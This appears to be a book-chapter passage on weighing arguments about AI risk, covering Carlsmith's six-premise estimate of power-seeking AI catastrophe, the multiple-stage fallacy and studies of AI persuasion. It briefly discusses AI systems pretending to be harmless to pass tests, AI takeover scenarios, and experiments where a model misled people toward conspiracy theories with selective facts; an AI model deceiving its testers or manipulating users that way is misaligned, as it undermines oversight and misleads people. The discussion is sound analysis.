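Once a listener knows what a speaker is claiming, they can ask how likely it is that every step behind the claim is true. An argument can sound convincing at each step and still probably fail. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For five steps at 80%, it is about 33%. The podcast arguments had a median of five premises, so this problem affects ordinary conversation as well as long essays. It also gives some support to the sceptics in the eight-week project, who trusted long arguments less than the concerned participants did.

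### Steps that stand or fall together

This simple multiplication works only if the steps are independent. Suppose five friends each have an 80% chance of arriving on time for dinner. The chance that all five are on time is 33% if their delays are unrelated, but 80% if they share a car.

The rule that covers both cases uses *conditional probability*, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true:

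chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B given A

In a longer chain, the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier steps are true. In the shared car, the first friend has an 80% chance of being on time, and if that friend is on time, the other four are too. Many real cases fall between this and full independence. If each later friend has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones are on time, the chance that all five are on time is about 65%.

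Someone might argue that AI will improve quickly, that safety research will fall behind, and that governments will react too late. Fast progress would make the other two more likely, so estimating each probability separately and multiplying them would understate the chance that all three happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose talk the machine-learning researchers liked least, applied this method to AI risk while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considers AI systems that can do three things. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He then estimates the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

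| Premise | Chance, given the premises above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
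| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He allows a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak, mainly because most of the work might be done by collections of specialised tools that don't plan as a whole.

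Carlsmith finds it much harder to say how difficult it will be to build safe systems. Today's training methods select systems that perform well, but developers do not directly control or understand the resulting goals. Still, they may be able to train out most of the power-seeking they can observe, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be harmless, but he thinks this would take fairly specific motives, and developers will probably be looking for it.

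He expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster. He also expects some careless developers to go ahead anyway, which would put pressure on the others. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people could still regain control even after a disaster of that size.

Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for each premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that the whole picture is "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with are already concerned.

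In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it doesn't show that his estimate for 2070 has risen again. Someone who is now certain of the first two rows of the table but keeps Carlsmith's other numbers would get about 10%.

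The table also helps locate disagreements. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and David Thorstad both reviewed Carlsmith's argument, and they gave similar chances that people will be able to build such systems, 77% and 75%. But Kokotajlo gave a 75% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build, and Thorstad gave 0.1%. They put the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power at 95% and 0.5%. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while Thorstad's was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Further explanation of how fast AI is improving would do little to narrow this gap.

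### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate. He was one of the reviewers who worried that Carlsmith's method makes outcomes look less likely than they are. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016, using an election forecast as his example.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

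A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might not have been crazy in 2015. He objects to how Silver reached his estimate. Someone who has watched Trump win four stages should raise their estimate of his chances in the next two. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough when they only imagine those victories in advance.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Trump is an exceptionally good campaigner. If he is, his chance of passing each stage is 90%, and otherwise it is 40%. His average chance at a single stage is 55%, and six independent stages at 55% would give him about a 3% chance of the nomination. The correct answer is 16%, because every stage depends on how good a campaigner he is. If he passes the first four, he is very probably a good campaigner, and his chance of passing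 the last two is 76%.

Yudkowsky describes two other ways the method goes wrong. People may leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. A sceptic can then make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspects that this happened to Carlsmith. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step at around 50%, so six steps will come out near 1.5% and three near 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares got 77% from a version with three premises and 69% from the version with six, and concluded that he had made the same mistake.

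Carlsmith also got about 5% from a shorter version of the argument with three premises. This is weaker support than it looks, because he was already used to the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Carlsmith's better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. It would be silly to call it a fallacy to assign a low probability to someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks that if several steps share a cause, the argument should include that cause as a premise, as in the example of the good campaigner. He agrees with Soares that a trillion-dollar disaster and a complete loss of human power may be more closely linked than he had assumed in his estimates. But he sees little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives.

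Readers of Yudkowsky's post added that the name "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the multiplication rule is false. The rule is correct, so anyone who objects to an estimate should say which step is optional or which conditional probability is too low.

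### What a vivid story hides

Judging a claim without breaking it into steps can also lead to error. A good story makes each event seem to lead naturally to the next, so a listener may judge it by how well it fits together. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood would also be a flood in North America.

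This mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, pushes estimates up, the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people fail to multiply. In everyday life, one success often makes the next more likely, so not multiplying may do less harm there than in a puzzle about independent events. A detailed scenario of an AI takeover is more like the puzzle if its steps depend on unrelated things, such as a breakthrough in chemistry and a mistake by a government.

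A listener can check for both mistakes by estimating the conclusion's probability directly, then estimating it step by step. If the answers are 40% and 5%, at least one is wrong. The listener can then look for a weak step they overlooked in the story, or a shared cause they left out when multiplying.

### Counting other routes

When a step fails, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true for another reason. Suppose one route to a catastrophe has a 5% chance and an independent route has a 10% chance. The chance of avoiding both is 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 14.5%, nearly three times the chance from the first route alone.

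Routes that depend on the same event add less to the total probability than independent routes do. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 19%. But suppose both require an event with a 20% chance, such as a particular breakthrough, after which each has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one happens is only 15%. Someone who lists dozens of scenarios that all need the same breakthrough, and combines them as though they were independent, will get a total that is far too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about lists of alternatives in general.

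It also matters whether the steps are *sufficient* or *necessary* for the outcome. Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe, so their product, 5%, is the lowest probability he could consistently give it, and he adds a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. If an outcome requires every step, the product is the highest probability it could have. People often multiply the steps of a story and treat the result as the probability of the outcome, without checking which case applies.

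### The hopeful argument is a chain too

People who expect AI to go well also rely on several steps, though they rarely write them down. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups, by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each, independently, it would have a 59% chance of surviving. The 90% is invented, and a list of five dangers doesn't show that any of them is likely.

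Soares shows that the result of multiplying probabilities depends heavily on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that requires every step to hold. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares does not endorse these numbers, but they look as modest and reasonable as Carlsmith's, and they make catastrophe the likely outcome.

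Carlsmith answered that humanity does not clearly need all three, since it might survive with less time or less competent researchers. If it had a 60% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its total chance would be about 69%. Humanity might also survive because powerful AI proves too hard to build, governments ban it, its goals don't conflict with human survival, or people detect and disable dangerous systems.

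Arguments for worrying less about AI also contain debatable premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one in which AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the danger, and people already have other good reasons to reduce them. The argument's conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. This also requires the premise that the work people do for those other reasons will be enough, which the paper calls open to debate.

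Koçak and colleagues found another example among their podcast guests. Five of them reasoned that humanity already faces dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so AI is more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. This argument holds only if AI would reduce those dangers by more than the danger it would add.

### Which outcome is the default?

Suppose someone gives each of three things about AI a 50% chance of going well. If a catastrophe requires all three to go badly, its probability is 12.5%. If survival requires all three to go well, the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%. The person is equally unsure in both cases but starts from a different *default*, the outcome they expect unless several things happen to prevent it.

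In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity must steer a narrow course to avoid them. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%, and he objects to people who think he is predicting one narrow chain of disasters. In his view, a powerful AI will not care about human survival unless someone succeeds in making it care, so people who expect survival have to explain how that will happen.

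Sceptics think the burden of proof is on people who worry about AI, because humanity has survived every earlier technology, usually by noticing and correcting problems, and predictions of the end of the world have always failed. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that its thesis depends on three unanswered questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's title promises evidence the book does not contain. All three work in AI, and their critics say that work endangers the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

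Some concerned people reply that weak evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way, because both sides expect none before AI is much more powerful. But this reply is not a reason to believe the claim, and it leaves both sides arguing over a prediction they cannot yet test.

Each default is an estimate of how likely things are to go wrong if nobody does anything special, and it needs reasons like any other estimate. Even if most possible outcomes are ruinous, it does not follow that ruin is likely, because counting outcomes is a poor guide to what will happen, as Thorstad's Dreamland example showed. The record of human survival is an imperfect guide too, since it includes no superintelligence.

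Who should bear the burden of proof before a company may build a superintelligence is a separate question from how likely catastrophe is. Engineers must show that a bridge is safe before it opens, and many people think AI developers should have to do the same. Opponents answer that building codes grew out of long experience with bridges, while nobody yet knows what would prove an advanced AI safe, so the requirement would amount to a ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still support the requirement if they consider even a small chance too high.

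### Asking for the missing step

Nobody can do this arithmetic until the speaker has said what the steps are. The 2025 LessWrong dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* shows how useful it can be to ask. Its two participants, Tsvi and Abram, both took the danger of AI seriously. Tsvi wanted to know why people were so sure that AGI would arrive within a few years. Abram gave roughly a 50% chance that by 2029 there would be a general AI capable of improving itself rapidly and without limit.

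Tsvi said he had often asked confident people to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success, so he wrote down his own guess at it. He thought they reasoned that AI keeps learning new tasks, and that although it may still do badly at truly novel ones, it has improved so steadily that current research will soon produce AI that succeeds at those too.

The argument from steady improvement to success at novel tasks is missing a step, and Tsvi suggested three possibilities for what it could be. AI's successes might already be getting more creative and will continue to do so. AI might not need to be creative to help human researchers invent a creative successor. Or it might already be fully creative. Each possibility needs different evidence, so a listener who accepts the argument without asking which one is meant does not know which claim they have accepted. Tsvi challenged the first by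 asking "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" and added that people should not just say "obviously".

Abram responded by spelling out one of his own arguments. He compared GPT-1, released in 2018, to a primary school pupil in writing ability, GPT-4 to an undergraduate, and Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, to a graduate student. He had argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi pointed out that these systems learned mainly from text written by humans, so stopping near the human level would not be a coincidence. Abram agreed that this defeated his argument as written.

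Abram still kept his conclusion, but gave another reason for it. AI companies had changed their training methods twice in a few years. Training on people's ratings lets a model aim for the best answers people can recognise, rather than the best they can write. Training on problems with checkable answers depends even less on human ability. Abram had said which step was wrong and replaced it, so Tsvi could now examine the replacement, even if Abram was retreating to a new argument whenever the old one failed.

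Another participant, Mateusz, compared their exchange to a game of whack-a-mole. Sceptics about AI safety often suggest a fix for each danger that someone names, and people who are worried about AI reply that the next danger, still unnamed, will kill everyone. Mateusz argued that, by the same reasoning, Abram should expect AI progress to run into obstacles that nobody had named yet. Abram answered that researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again, but a failure to control a superintelligence might be final.

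A step with a 50% chance of success on one attempt has a 97% chance if people get five independent attempts. But attempts that all fail for the same reason are not independent, and Tsvi suspected that today's AI lacks some basic ideas that more attempts of the same kind would not supply. Abram himself had found that language models usually made a basic logical error when he asked them to prove new theorems. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 suggests that researchers could overcome at least this obstacle. But a computer can check every attempt at a proof, and few other problems offer such quick and reliable feedback.

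## Why being convinced by an argument can be weak evidence

A listener who asks for each missing step, and gets it, may end up convinced. But skilled speakers can make false claims convincing too, so a change of mind is strong evidence for a claim only if the listener would probably have rejected an equally skilful argument for a false one.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

The best-known case for distrusting your own conviction is Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and "learned helplessness" is psychologists' name for giving up after repeated failure.) A friend of Alexander's had complained that few people have the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting a conclusion after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that it would be a terrible idea for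 most people to have this skill.

1. A skilled arguer can defeat someone who knows less about the subject, whichever of them is right.
2. Some skilled arguers defend false theories.
3. A listener who knows little about the subject finds these false theories about as convincing as true ones.
4. Such a listener's conviction is therefore no evidence that a theory is true.
5. The listener should keep the belief they started with, which usually means accepting what established experts think.

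Alexander supports the third step with his own experience as a reader. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth several more times.

Reading other crackpots stopped Alexander from being swayed by Velikovsky's arguments. Some were almost as bright and eloquent as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have practically proved his theory, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he sides with the professors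 of archaeology.

He trusts his own reasoning in most cases and stops relying on it only for infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. An outsider to AI might likewise trust their own reasoning on some claims in a conversation but not on others. Anyone can see that a robot can't fetch coffee while it is off, but few people can check a forecast of how quickly AI will automate AI research.

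Alexander overstates the last step when he writes that if someone has a good argument against the mainstream history of the Bronze Age, he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that they are right. A person who ignores an argument keeps the probability they started with, which might be 5% rather than zero. Most people can safely neglect a 5% chance of being wrong about the Bronze Age, but a 5% chance of human extinction would deserve attention even from someone whom no argument had moved.

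### What conviction is worth in numbers

Suppose 50 of 1,000 strange claims are true, so a listener starts by giving each a 5% chance of being true. A skilled speaker then explains every claim at length. The table compares a listener who misses most errors with one who knows the subject well enough to catch them. The numbers are invented.

| | Misses most errors | Catches most errors |
|---|---|---|
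| True claims that convince | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| False claims that convince | 570 of 950 (60%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Likelihood ratio of being convinced | 1.5 | 9 |
| Belief after being convinced | about 7% | about 32% |
| Belief after staying unconvinced | about 1.3% | about 0.6% |

Both listeners may feel equally sure afterward. The first should raise their belief in a claim from 5% to only about 7%, because most of the claims that convince them are false. The second has much better evidence, but a claim that convinces them is still more likely to be false than true, because so few of the claims were true to begin with.

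The bottom row shows that if the first listener stays unconvinced, their belief in the claim should fall by about three-quarters, a much bigger change than being convinced would justify. A speaker who cannot persuade someone so easily persuaded probably has a bad argument. This assumes the speaker explained the claim fully, since someone who has heard only the conclusion may be unconvinced just because the steps are missing.

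Being convinced again after a second discussion with the same speaker adds little evidence. The listener will probably miss any errors they missed the first time, so the two judgments are not independent. Learning more about the subject helps more, because it makes the listener better at catching errors.

### How true surprises get through

If everyone followed Alexander's policy, nobody would accept a surprising truth. What sounds strange also depends on who a person spends time with. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, so someone who grew up there and refused to be argued out of astrology would believe in it for life.

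He answers that some people should not follow the policy, and he is glad that they don't. People who take arguments seriously are more likely to become homeopaths, or even terrorists, and everyone else's stubbornness limits the harm from such mistakes. But only people who take arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong and make the idea familiar enough for others to consider it.

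Alexander gives responsible doctors as an example of useful stubbornness. A critic once complained to him that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies, and also that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore new studies because so many turn out to be wrong. They wait until many studies and reviews have confirmed a result, so they eventually accept surprising results that are true, though slowly.

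A law student who commented on the essay described a case in which it was right to be stubborn. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a law allowing compulsory sterilisation. The student had studied the history and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for the law. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student could not say whether Butler had seen something the others missed or had just been lucky.

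Alexander's answer works better for medicine than for AI risk. Doctors can wait for another trial before adopting a new drug, but if the concerned are right about AI, the decisive test of their claim would be the catastrophe. So they need smaller, earlier tests, such as the demonstrations that many sceptics in the eight-week project wanted.

### Facts that a speaker chooses to show

A listener who checks every fact can still end up with a false belief, because the speaker chooses which facts to mention. Evidence selected this way is called *filtered evidence*.

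Suppose ten independent facts bear on a claim, and each has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If a listener looks up three of the facts at random and all three favour the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. If a speaker instead looks at all ten and mentions three favourable ones, the ratio is only about 1.2, because the speaker could find at least three 99% of the time if the claim is true and 83% of the time if it is false. The listener learns three true facts either way, but should raise a 5% belief to 15% in the first case and to only 6% in the second.

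Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how far a one-sided speaker can shift people's beliefs. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of the model had similar effects.

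These results support Alexander's third step, since on average people moved as far towards mostly false conclusions as away from them. When the AI argued for a theory, people also rated its arguments as stronger and said it told them more they didn't already know. Very large changes in belief were a better sign of truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of people who heard the case against a theory and only 7% of those who heard the case for one, although people who started at about 55 had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

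In another experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. This made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but hardly less effective at debunking them. Sometimes the model began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. Its arguments for the theories still raised average belief in them by 4.6 points, although only about 6% of the claims in those arguments were clearly false. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

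A listener has better evidence when the speaker says only true things, but still has to find out what the speaker left out. Asking the speaker for the strongest facts on the other side helps. A speaker who has studied AI risk for years and can't name any either hasn't looked for them or is withholding them.

### Obscurity that passes for depth

People are sometimes impressed by an explanation because they don't understand it. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described this in *The Guru Effect* (2010). He observes that we normally count obscurity as a flaw, but readers of an intellectual guru often judge what they don't understand to be profound. He traces the effect to how people trust and interpret each other. If you trust a writer, it is reasonable to assume that a puzzling sentence has a point and to keep looking for it. If you don't find it, you may decide that the point is too deep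 for you.

Sperber argues that admiration for a guru who writes obscurely can feed on itself across a whole population. Each new reader hears that many intelligent people admire the guru, and takes that as a reason to be patient with the next obscure passage. If none of those admirers understood the guru either, having more of them adds no evidence that the guru is right.

Knowing about inferential distance can make people more vulnerable to admiring ideas they don't understand. Someone who has learned that important ideas may take many steps to explain can use this to excuse any speaker who makes no sense, and a bad speaker can offer the same excuse. One way to check is to ask several admirers, separately, to explain the idea in plain words and give an example. If their explanations conflict, at least some of them have not understood it.

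### Who stays for the long discussion

People sometimes defend a strange claim by saying that nearly everyone who has studied it for a long time accepts it. That is weak evidence if the people who didn't accept it stopped studying it.

Suppose 100 people join a reading group about AI risk, and 30 of them find the worry plausible at the start. Over the next few months, 90% of the doubters get bored and leave, along with 20% of those who find the worry plausible. That leaves 7 doubters and 24 people who find it plausible, so the second group's share has risen from 30% to 77%. The remaining members may well think that long study persuades people, even though nobody has changed their mind.

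Arguments go through a similar selection. In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere explains his unease with very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. One reason he gives is that selection effects influence which arguments people discover and pass on. If a hundred clever people spend years looking for reasons to expect a catastrophe, and five look for reasons not to, the hundred will probably find more reasons and polish them better, whatever the truth is. A newcomer who compares the two sets of arguments is partly measuring how many people worked on each.

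Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. A concept such as "goal" may fit future machines so badly that a step containing it is neither clearly true nor clearly false, so the problem goes beyond multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Separately, he criticises how the community of people concerned about AI risk forms its beliefs. He still considers the risk important, and objects only to treating catastrophe as almost certain. He worried that putting his unease into words would lead him to rationalise it, and he invited forum readers to tell him if he was "the crazy one".

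One reader with similar doubts gave an example of a neglected argument. Some people claim that making an AI risk-averse would be futile. The reader objected that this overlooks two things: detection, shutdown and threats from humans would discourage a cautious AI from drastic action, and the chance to trade with humans would give it an alternative. Whether or not this objection succeeds, someone who had heard only the case for futility would not know about it.

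A belief can be true even if the people who hold it were selected for accepting it. Students who can't accept quantum mechanics seldom finish a physics degree, but quantum mechanics is still true. Selection also favors reassuring arguments, because AI companies have the money and talented staff to find them, and people who think the subject is silly leave before they hear the best case for worry. Selection is therefore a reason to give less weight to agreement among those who stayed, on either side.

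A fairer test counts everyone who started the discussion, including those who dropped out. The eight-week project did this, and its sceptics hardly changed their views. People in the Harvard audience did change theirs, but they had chosen to attend.

### Conversations that persuade with facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and people rated their agreement with a political statement before and after.

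The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point.

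The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to provide facts, a version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to explain the added persuasiveness, because one model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make things up. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong.

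*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people. The AI models moved listeners by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among listeners who talked to an AI and initially opposed its position, 48% ended up supporting it.

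The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

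These were short typed conversations between strangers, mostly about government policy, so the size of the effects may not carry over to an evening's discussion of AI risk. But the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. Anyone who has argued about AI for years, on either side, can make factual claims much faster than a newcomer can check them. A newcomer who feels well informed afterwards may be responding to the number of claims.

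### When factual conversation corrects a false belief

Conversation can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. In two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than it did among people who talked to the AI about something else. In the first experiment, the researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the conversation.

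These figures come from the original article, which was later corrected. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a formal warning published in Science in 2026, reports that the researchers had applied their rules for including participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The main finding still looks solid. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20% in belief, lasting two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

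Here too, relevant facts and evidence seem to have been the main reason people changed their minds. *Just the facts* pointed to this in an experiment that varied features of these conversations with 1,297 people. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the debunking also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so it did not depend on special trust in machines.

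A theory is harder to debunk when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of conversation in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points more than in a comparison group. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how little anyone knew. Arguments about superintelligence are also hard to check against facts, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

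Together, these experiments show that a conversation full of facts can move people towards the truth or away from it. Most people can't tell which is happening during the conversation, so they need to check afterwards.

### Telling understanding from exhaustion

People sometimes agree because they have run out of objections, or because they are tired and want to stop. A good first check is to restate the argument's steps without help. This can expose gaps in understanding, as happened when Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday devices. Passing the check doesn't show that the argument is true, since both sides in the eight-week project could mostly pass it.

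Someone who has understood an argument should be able to say which step is weakest and how the conclusion would change without it. A listener who thinks all the steps are equally certain has probably accepted the argument as a whole without judging each step.

A prediction that the speaker never mentioned is harder to fake. Someone who understands the off-switch argument can work out when the coffee robot would leave its switch alone, but someone who has only memorised "AI will resist being switched off" would expect it to resist every time.

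Two other checks have direct experimental support. One is to wait and see whether the agreement lasts. In Hackenburg and Tappin's study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues returned to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Much of the agreement people feel at the end of a persuasive conversation is evidently temporary. But a belief that lasts is not necessarily true. The debunking conversations had lasting effects, but the researchers who promoted conspiracy theories in their experiment corrected the false beliefs immediately, for ethical reasons, so they could not find out whether those beliefs would have faded faster.

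The other is to hear a capable opponent. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told people that it had misled them and had a second AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before either conversation. In a later experiment, people who had heard arguments against the theories also had a second conversation, and the effect of those arguments survived. The second conversation separated good persuasion from bad much better than the listeners' own conviction had.

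The researchers had already told people that the first AI had deceived them, which gave the second AI an advantage that an ordinary opponent lacks. In a real dispute, the opponent may be the one misleading people. A listener should therefore let the original speaker reply, and check whether their own view starts to settle. If it keeps changing to agree with whoever spoke last, as Alexander's did with Velikovsky, the listener cannot yet judge the arguments and should go back to the probability they started with.

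## Whom to believe when you cannot check the argument

A listener who cannot judge the arguments can still judge the people making them, as most people do when choosing a doctor. Philosophers who study disagreements between experts have mostly recommended this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that a novice who tries to settle the issue directly is competing with people who have years of training.

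The best-known treatment is by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who has to choose between two people who both claim to be experts. The novice knows too little about the subject to rely on their own opinion of it. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described such trust as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes have good reasons for it, and lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

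1. the experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other;
2. whether other experts agree with them;
3. what people who assess expertise think of them, including the degrees and posts they have earned;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record of being right.

### What an outsider can learn from a debate

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot check it and *exoteric* if the novice can. The claim that training tends to produce machines that seek power is esoteric for almost everyone, while the claim that LeCun called Dario Amodei "deluded" is exoteric because anyone can look it up. If a novice checks a handful of a speaker's exoteric statements and finds several of them wrong, they have good reason to trust the rest less.

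The course of a debate can also be evidence of who knows more. Suppose Ann answers every point that Ben makes, while Ben leaves several of hers unanswered. A novice may be unable to tell whether Ann's answers are correct, but can reasonably infer that she knows more than Ben. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence of knowledge, Goldman warns, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

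Counting unanswered points seldom settles disputes about AI. In the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, Russell and LeCun each answered the other's main points, so a novice could not have picked a winner this way.

### Who counts as an expert

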